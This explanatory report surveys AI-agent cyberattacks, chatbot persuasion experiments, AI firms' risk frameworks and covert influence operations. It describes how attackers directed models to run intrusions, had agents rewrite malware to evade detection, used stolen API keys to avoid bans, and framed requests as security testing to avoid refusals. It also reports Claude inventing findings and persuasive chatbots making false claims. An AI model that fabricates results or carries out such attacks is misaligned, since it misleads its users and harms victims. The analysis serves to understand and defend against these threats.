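Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic described as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

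Anthropic believed this was the first documented cyberattack that AI carried out at scale and largely without human intervention. In a campaign the company had found three months earlier, people directed the operation throughout.

### What security researchers disputed

Many security researchers doubted parts of this account. Their first objection was that it lacked evidence they could check. Companies that expose a hacking group usually publish indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file names left by the attackers. Defenders can search their systems for these traces, and other researchers can use them to test whether the company has blamed the right group. Anthropic published none, and it did not explain how it concluded that the group was Chinese or worked for a state.

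Researchers also pointed out that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on free programs that security testers already use, such as network scanners and password crackers. Anthropic had said the same, but concluded that other groups could copy the campaign because anyone can download the tools. The campaign is poor evidence that AI can invent new kinds of attack, but better evidence that it can replace much of the labour in a familiar one.

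Anthropic's claim about how autonomously the AI worked is the hardest to assess. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of activity, and wrote that the pace "proves" the AI was working autonomously. A person could not have typed each instruction at several operations per second, but an ordinary script can work that fast too. Claude's ability to choose its next step based on what it had just found is more convincing evidence, because someone writing a script would have to foresee each situation.

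The percentage also depends on what one counts. In Anthropic's two worked examples, people supplied at most about a seventh of the working time, which fits the company's estimate. But those examples leave out the time the attackers spent building the system that directed Claude. Counting time also gives a two-minute decision to attack a government agency less weight than an hour of scanning, even though the decision matters more.

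Anthropic has since answered some of this by listing indicators of compromise for several newer hacking groups in its September 2026 report on misuse, which also contained the biological cases. Microsoft had already described one of the methods used by one of these groups in July. These publications make the newer cases easier to check, but they do not supply the missing evidence for the 2025 campaign. Government agencies later gave the general claim stronger support when they found other attackers using AI agents in much the same way.

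### Spies, extortionists and a lone hacktivist

The cyber cases in the September report date from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of them, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack instead of just answering questions. Anthropic wrote that the method used in the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking with its stronger models, Mythos and Fable.

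In one case, a Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine's government or with military drones. Anthropic linked the operation to a group known as Midnight Blizzard. The operators copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

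Their main innovation was avoiding detection. When a security company learns to recognise a piece of malicious software, the attackers normally have to spend time rewriting it. This group had AI agents watch for detection and rebuild the software until security products stopped recognising it. If that works reliably, defenders lose one of their main ways of slowing attackers down.

Anthropic banned several people whom it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. At another company, they used a single stolen login token to gain full control of its cloud systems in about three hours. They also attacked a business software supplier and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

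A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates in Hunan targeted about 50 organisations and also searched for new flaws in network and security devices. Its AI agents examined the devices' software, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in the group's laboratory. One of these searches found more than a dozen possible zero-day vulnerabilities in a month.

In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking, politically motivated hacker attacked European parties, media and think tanks. The hacker used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, and took over at least four sites. The hacker also copied about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, some of which listed people's political opinions.

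The hacktivist ran the whole month-long campaign on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI service and charge the key's owner. Some of the extortionists also used keys they found in their victims' systems. The thief gets free computing, and the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer, which makes the attacker harder for an AI company to identify and ban. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, partly to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed to get it.

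Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they are a poor guide to ordinary misuse. It also studied 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for their ability to get AI to coordinate the many steps of an attack, rather than for their technical skill. But the most common use of AI was to write malicious software or similar tools, which about two-thirds of the accounts had done, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of the study by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

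### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

An AI company can ban people only from its own models. By autumn 2026, attackers had ARTEX, a free tool that users could connect to almost any model. It turns a goal given in plain language into commands and has a team of AI agents carry them out.

The Chinese security engineer who developed ARTEX released it in the summer of 2026 for authorised testing, in which an organisation lets people attack its systems to find weak points. Criminals and state-sponsored groups soon adopted it. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reported that the developer withdrew it on 8 October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. By then, other people had copied it and a commercial version was available.

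On 13 November, the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warned that attackers had been using the tool since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. Some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though some may have belonged to legitimate testers.

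On the ARTEX systems that investigators examined, the models most popular with attackers came from the Chinese developer DeepSeek's "Flash" family. These models were cheap and capable enough, and they did not seem to refuse when the user described the work as security testing. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos could not have prevented these attacks, because the attackers did not need a model that strong.

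The best-known victim was the European Commission, which detected an attack on 22 October. It was the first cyberattack using an AI tool that the European Union had reported, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). A spokesperson called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but did not name the tool. Politico reported that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified the tool as ARTEX.

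The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused some of the disruption. Martin (2026) also reports in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand.

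Other governments soon issued their own warnings. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Switzerland, Italy and Germany published similar alerts (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*). The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations.

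On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described ARTEX as an example of a wider shift to largely automated attacks. The title uses "super intelligence" because a presidential order directs US agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

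In May 2025, the NCSC forecast that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more efficient, making attacks more frequent and intense. In June 2026, the Five Eyes agencies warned that attacks using powerful AI might be only months away, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). The first ARTEX attacks known to the FBI came about two months later, although they mostly used cheap models.

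### New attacks or cheaper ones

National agencies mostly describe familiar attacks that have become faster and cheaper. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) states that tools such as ARTEX change neither the techniques attackers use nor the vulnerabilities they target. The NCSC likewise did not find attackers exploiting new weaknesses, and thought good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

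The FBI has warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex attacks on several targets at once. This can be true even if the techniques are old. A beginner who could not have broken into a bank last year gains a new ability even if experienced attackers have used the same method for a decade.

For most of the groups Anthropic described, AI reduced the labor needed for work they already did. Midnight Blizzard and ShinyHunters had both carried out large operations without it, and the Chinese group of 2025 was already well resourced. AI let them attack more targets with fewer people, but they could probably have attacked any one of those targets without it.

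The hacktivist's campaign is a better candidate for an attack that AI made possible. One person found a way to exploit an undocumented weakness, built the tools and kept up attacks on several organisations for a month. Anthropic argued that a year earlier, campaigns of this kind would have needed many skilled operators. But it did not establish what this person could have done without AI, and someone who can direct a team of AI agents may already be a good programmer.

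The Hunan students only partly fit either description. They were not beginners, since one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. But their small team found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, which used to require a specialist laboratory. Their work is also the main exception to the agencies' remark that attackers are exploiting nothing new. Anthropic reported attempts to break into government devices of the kind the students had studied, but did not tie any successful break-in to one of the new flaws.

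If attacks take much less time, hackers may also choose different targets. Skilled hackers have limited time, so they used to ignore a small supplier's website or an old staff portal unless it gave them access to something valuable. The FBI found that ARTEX is especially good at breaking into such neglected systems. The NCSC warned that AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Attacks on these systems were always technically possible and have now become likely.

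AI agents are easy to detect because they try many things quickly and produce a lot of suspicious traffic. But a security team that needs half a day to respond gains little from an early alarm if the attackers finish in three hours. The NCSC also expects that future tools may be quieter, and one of its senior officials thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

### How much harm, and how much of it comes from AI

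No reliable total exists for the harm. Public figures come from individual cases and mostly count stolen records, which are a poor measure of what the victims lost. In South Korea, attackers using ARTEX took personal information about some 67,000 people from financial institutions. The victims and the use of AI are well documented in that case, but it is not well established whether the attackers could have succeeded without AI.

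Accounts of an attack can change even on basic facts. The FBI's November alert stated that an attack on users of a ConnectWise backup service had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of their customers' systems. In the text that Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) carried six days later, the attackers had only attempted to sign in, and this version is safer to rely on.

Physical damage would be much more serious. In early November, the head of the NCSC said that Britain was likely to face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). The incidents CISA described already include attacks on American infrastructure organisations, but CISA did not say what the attackers reached, which matters because reading a power company's email is far less serious than cutting off the electricity.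 Among Anthropic's cases, the closest to physical damage was one in which extortionists claimed they could control the electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

It is also hard to tell how much of any rise in attacks is due to AI. Five US government departments, including Defense and the Treasury, reported cyber incidents during the autumn, but *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA would not reveal how many federal agencies the AI tools had affected. Without that number, nobody outside government can work out AI's share. Even an accurate share would include attacks that the same people would have carried out anyway with older tools.

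Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence had emerged of a link between ARTEX and the November outages. The FBI published its first ARTEX alert during the outages, so the timing could suggest one.

AI-assisted attacks are difficult to count. Investigators can recognise ARTEX partly because it sometimes leaves its own name in network traffic, which a careful attacker can remove. Official counts will therefore miss some of the most competent attackers. They may also rise simply because security teams began looking for these tools in the autumn, when the warnings came out. Agencies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many intrusions they investigate each month with and without signs of AI agents, and how they tell the difference.

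## Experiments on political persuasion by chatbots

Researchers can study persuasion under much better control than cyberattacks, because they can randomly assign people to talk to a persuasive chatbot and then compare everyone's opinions. On 4 December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published two large studies in which conversations of six to nine minutes changed political opinions, often by more than campaign adverts do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that slipped its arguments into people's everyday conversations and found that it changed their opinions very little.

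### How to measure a persuasion effect

A persuasion effect is the average change in attitude that a message or conversation causes, measured against a control group. Suppose 2,000 people rate a plan to ban cars from city centres, from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). Half of them then discuss the plan with a chatbot that argues for it, while the other half, the control group, chat about cooking. Everyone then rates the plan again. If the first group's average rises from 40 to 49 and the control group's from 40 to 41, the persuasion effect is 8 points. The control group's 1-point rise is subtracted because it happened without the chatbot's arguments.

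An average of 8 points could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in five moved by 40 points and nobody else moved. It also doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides. Someone who goes from 20 to 28 still opposes the ban, but someone who goes from 46 to 54 now supports it, so the same effect changes more votes when many people start near the middle.

In many earlier experiments, people read a message rather than talking with a chatbot. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that such messages could shift attitudes even on polarised subjects such as a ban on assault weapons. A study led by Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the AI Security Institute, found that larger models brought diminishing returns in persuasiveness when people read a single message.

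In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking to an AI model durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which made conversation look more powerful as a means of persuasion. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. A standard deviation describes how widely people's answers spread. If it were 25 points on a 100-point scale, the reduction would be about 11 points. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages on controversial political issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

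### Candidates in three national elections

The *Nature* study, by Lin and colleagues, tested whether chatbots could change how people felt about candidates. In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of them. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random and instructed the chatbots to be respectful and factual. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

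The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump, according to Cornell University's account of the research, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) also gives 3.9 points for Trump voters. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* instead reports a larger shift among Harris voters, at almost four points, than among Trump voters, at about 2.3. Cornell's figures are safer to use because David Rand, a senior author of the study, works there.

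Chatbots had much larger effects in Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 and 2,118 people before the 2025 elections. Voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study, reports that the effect also reached double figures in Massachusetts, on a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. One plausible explanation is that most Americans already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris, while fewer had thought much about psychedelics.

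About a third of the effect in the United States remained after a month. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that roughly one person in 25 in the United States, and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, changed how they intended to vote. Most of the people whose views shifted had therefore only become a little warmer towards a candidate they still planned to vote against. The chatbots had little effect on people who already agreed with them.

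Lin and colleagues also checked the chatbots' claims, using an AI fact-checker they had compared with professional human fact-checkers. Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots that supported the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the difference. Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, pointed out that social media users on the right share more inaccurate information than those on the left, and the models may have learned from such material. The comparison included only three right-leaning candidates, so the pattern might partly reflect their particular campaigns.

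### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes AI models persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message from the same model.

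The researchers then varied one feature at a time. The table shows how many points each change added to the persuasion effect, which typically started at 7 to 11 points.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's main training | 1.6 |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Sending the most persuasive of several draft replies, open-weight models | 2.3 |
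| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

Model size affected persuasiveness less than many people had feared. Larger models were reliably more persuasive when the researchers had trained them all for conversation in the same way, but size made no reliable difference among models that companies had trained for conversation themselves. In that second group, the newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than two models that were probably much larger. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be equal in size, so OpenAI's later training probably accounts for the 3.5-point difference between them.

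In the most successful persuasion training, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn. A second model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, then picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This method made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot may therefore not need a leading company's model, and could avoid that company's safeguards.

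Each chatbot also received one of eight instructions. Telling it to provide facts and evidence gave an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use, recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own experiences, did worse than the basic instruction. They might still work well when people use them, since a listener may not believe that a chatbot cares.

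Personalisation made the chatbots little more persuasive, although politicians and journalists have worried for years about campaigns that tailor messages to individual voters. The researchers gave some models each person's opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age and party. No method increased persuasion by more than one point.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot built for maximum persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. They reached these estimates by statistically combining the most persuasive settings.

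### More claims and less accuracy

In persuasive conversations, the chatbot made many checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the study's conditions. This correlation alone does not prove that the claims persuaded people, because an instruction to use facts may also change a chatbot's tone or the length of its replies. Stronger evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who found that a chatbot became much less persuasive when they stopped it from using facts.

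Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. Of 466,769 fact-checked claims, 81% were accurate overall. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Under the maximum-persuasion settings, a chatbot would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which about seven (30%) would be inaccurate. An average chatbot in the study made between five and six, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

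Falsehood does not seem to make these chatbots persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts. Rand's explanation for the false claims is that a chatbot under pressure to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. Developers may therefore be able to make a persuasive chatbot more accurate without making it less persuasive. When the researchers trained open-weight models on earlier successful conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by about five percentage points and persuasiveness did not fall.

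Listeners are unlikely to correct for inaccurate claims themselves. In a later study of chatbots and human persuaders, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### Chatbots against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether AI can persuade better than skilled people, as Sam Altman predicted in 2023. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine.

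AI beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6. It beat its strongest opponents, 56 elite debaters including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though they chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly.

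AI's advantage came largely from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and typing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The result therefore applies to typed conversations between strangers, and doesn't show whether AI could be more persuasive than a friend or a politician speaking face to face.

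When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The remaining effect suggests that participants had not simply been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, but few campaigns would value a shift that mostly faded before the election.

Experiments have also tested whether AI can change what people do, not just their opinions. In one of the experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a chat. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p and AI raised it by 21p. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate study of 14,779 people, in which participants were asked to sign real petitions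 with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

Providing facts about the issue changed opinions the most but was the least effective way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of techniques such as appealing to emotion and helping people plan what to do. The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, and behaviour mostly among people who had. A campaign could use one kind of chatbot to win over opponents and another to get supporters to act. Experiments that measure only opinions would miss much of the effect on supporters.

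### How much would carry over to an election

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk about politics with a chatbot. Outside an experiment, a campaign first has to get voters' attention. Participants in the *Science* study could have left after two exchanges and kept their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so many must have found the conversation interesting. They had still signed up for a survey, though, and voters who are free to do other things may be less willing to talk to a chatbot.

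Interest in political chats seems low. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Users asked for advice on how to vote in only about one conversation in 10,000. Adverts have smaller effects than political chats, but they reach people who would never start one.

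The experiments also gave one chatbot several minutes to make its case with no opponent to answer its claims, while real campaigns, as Vargiu and Nai point out, are full of competing messages. If both candidates had equally persuasive chatbots with the same reach, much of the effect could cancel out.

Turnout is another uncertainty, because a converted voter who stays at home adds no vote for the new candidate. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the American chatbots in the *Nature* study also encouraged their candidate's supporters to vote and discouraged the other side's supporters from voting. Vargiu and Nai write that the chatbots were better at converting opponents than at mobilising supporters. The petition study, which measured behaviour, found the reverse, but signing an online petition takes far less effort than going to a polling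 station.

A chatbot's effect on an election depends on how many people it reaches as well as how persuasive it is. Suppose five million people vote in a state, one candidate leads by 10,000 votes, and the other campaign persuades some of the leader's supporters to spend six minutes with its chatbot. If one in 25 switches sides, as in the American experiment, and a third of those switches last until election day, the campaign needs 75 conversations for each lasting switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so 5,000 switches would erase the lead. The campaign would therefore need conversations with 375,000 people, about 15% of the leader's supporters. If the conversations took place just before the election, with no time for the effect to fade, 125,000 would be enough.

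This calculation favors the chatbot by assuming that the leading campaign does not respond and that volunteers from the public are as persuadable as paid participants. It also attributes every change of mind to the chatbot, though some people would have changed their minds anyway. A campaign would find it very hard to arrange so many conversations, even though the computing for each one would cost little.

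### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A company that already runs a popular chatbot would not need to recruit anyone. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects. Grok's behaviour was obvious, but a company might do the same more subtly.

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service, recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which it openly argued against their view.

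One open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times the 0.034 shift from eight weeks of hidden persuasion. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved 21% of people and the hidden arguments about 1%.

One reason was that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it do so. Exposure would have been even lower if the researchers had not added an economic news story and suggested topics to the service after five weeks. Rarity explains only part of the difference, because the effect was still only 0.068 after the researchers adjusted for who had received the arguments. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open arguments.

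Timing probably made the difference look larger. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many users had seen the hidden arguments days or weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for these arguments in the final 24 hours, the adjusted effect was 0.14, still well under half that of the open conversation. This figure is less reliable because the researchers chose the group after the experiment.

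Although the chatbot was instructed to be subtle, its users were slightly more likely than other users to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These reactions could limit a company's influence as well as its sales. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), a chatbot that people saw as politically biased was less able to correct their economic misconceptions. Outsiders could also detect a covert effort to persuade users by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

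Small effects can still matter at scale. If a million voters in the imaginary state used such a chatbot, a 1% shift on a ballot proposal would change 10,000 votes and move the margin by 20,000, more than most campaigns could achieve with open conversations. However, the margin of error on the 1% estimate runs from −1.6% to 3.7%, so the true effect could be zero. Velez and colleagues also chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. A determined company could try for a larger effect by training the model to persuade instead of only instructing it to, which this experiment did not test.

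### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first, trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four main categories of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons and AI that acts autonomously. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025, eight months before the *Nature* and *Science* studies came out.

OpenAI's new framework tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not say which ones. Persuasion may well have failed on severity, because a manipulated election could be a disaster for a country without causing casualties or economic damage on the scale that OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires.

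OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways. It bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse such as covert influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and supported proposed state laws on labelling the origin of AI-made content. These measures apply mainly to how customers use a model, and do not require the company to test how persuasive a model is before releasing it.

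Critics told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that OpenAI was wrong to downgrade the risk of persuasion. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, objected that it was doing so as models became more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution argued that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children or for people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping a risk from their policies just as their models were getting closer to it. A LessWrong essay, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argued that persuasion would not remain the mundane, reversible problem OpenAI was treating it as.

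A safety researcher at another organisation, speaking anonymously, defended the decision to Goldman and Kahn, saying that persuasion was harder to define than help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and difficult to test before release. The later experiments partly support him. Researchers can measure persuasiveness precisely, but OpenAI's criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. The effect of the same kind of chatbot varied tenfold depending on how it reached people, so a test of the model alone would be a poor guide to the damage it could do.

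New laws have since led OpenAI to return to the subject. In May 2026, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets new requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers how the company assesses and reduces the risk of "harmful manipulation", alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the risks OpenAI considers most serious.

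## Covert influence operations that used AI

A covert influence operation is an attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Unlike researchers who pay participants, propagandists have to find their own audience. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described more than a dozen operations that had used their models, and most reached few real people. The exceptions mainly used radio stations, news sites or social media accounts that already had a following.

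### From the 2024 elections to the 2026 midterms

Many observers expected the 2024 US presidential election to be the "first AI election". According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts warned of a flood of deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos) and of fabricated evidence of fraud. US intelligence officials declassified reports on foreign operations that were already experimenting with AI.

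AI seems to have played a small part in paid campaigning in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified AI-generated adverts worth $50,000 in that election cycle. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that by October 2026 the project had identified 220, worth more than $137 million. The project thinks its 2026 figure is almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect, and the 2024 figure may be too low for the same reason. Advert spending is also a poor measure of covert activity and does not show whether anyone changed their vote.

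In 2024, Russia secretly channelled money to prominent right-leaning American influencers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. This effort did not need AI. The influencers already had large followings, which AI-written text cannot supply.

### How investigators rate an operation

Investigators count an operation's views, shares, comments and followers, and try to work out which come from real people rather than the operation's own fake accounts. Many then place the operation on the six-category Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later worked at OpenAI, published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020.

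- One: the content stays in one community on one platform.
- Two: it appears on several platforms without spreading beyond the operation's own accounts, or it reaches several communities on one platform.
- Three: real communities on several platforms pick it up.
- Four: mainstream media carry it.
- Five: celebrities or other prominent people repeat it.
- Six: it provokes a government response or a call to violence.

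The scale measures how content spreads, not how many people see it or change their minds, so an operation with a smaller audience can rank higher. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes two examples. One operation defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and a typical post drew fewer than ten reactions, but OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites had published some of its articles. The other served Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. It almost certainly reached more people, but OpenAI placed it in Category Three because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet repeat the content.

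Companies also apply the categories loosely, so a difference of one category means little. Anthropic put a Malaysian operation in Category Two and a Bangladeshi one in Category Three, although both used several platforms and it found no evidence that either had reached a wider audience.

### China's "cyber special operations"

The main case in OpenAI's February report concerned a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user repeatedly asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party in China and abroad. OpenAI's investigators learned a good deal about how the campaigns worked before the company banned the account.

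According to the user, 300 operators worked on these operations in one province, and other provinces had similar teams. They had posted millions of times on Chinese networks and tens of thousands of times on foreign ones, through thousands of accounts, many of them fake. The user mentioned more than 100 tactics, including flooding conversations with irrelevant posts, trolling dissidents and reporting their accounts for invented violations.

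The teams used AI to monitor and profile people, translate, write posts and produce internal documents. They relied mainly on open-weight models running on their own computers. In one monthly report, the user wrote that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. The operation seems to have made minor use of ChatGPT, for editing, and none of the campaign content that OpenAI found online appeared to come from its models.

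In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT for more substantial help. The target was Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month and had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The plan had six parts:

- post and amplify negative comments about her;
- send Japanese politicians complaints about her stance on immigration from fake foreign residents;
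- stir up anger over the cost of living;
- accuse her of far-right leanings;
- direct public anger at American tariffs, and so away from China;
- spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to help. About two weeks later, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report that clearly described the same campaign. The operators had gone ahead without ChatGPT, keeping five of the six parts and dropping Inner Mongolia. The report included a hashtag that translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for it and found it beside memes of Takaichi on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. Four of the five cartoons on the artist's Pixiv page were labelled as AI-generated, so the operators had probably used another model.

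Hardly anyone saw the campaign's content. By late November, no video on its YouTube channel had more than four views, the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108, and posts on X typically drew no reaction at all. OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. But engagement was also low in the user's figures for the unit's wider work. Of more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, fewer than 150, or about 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments.

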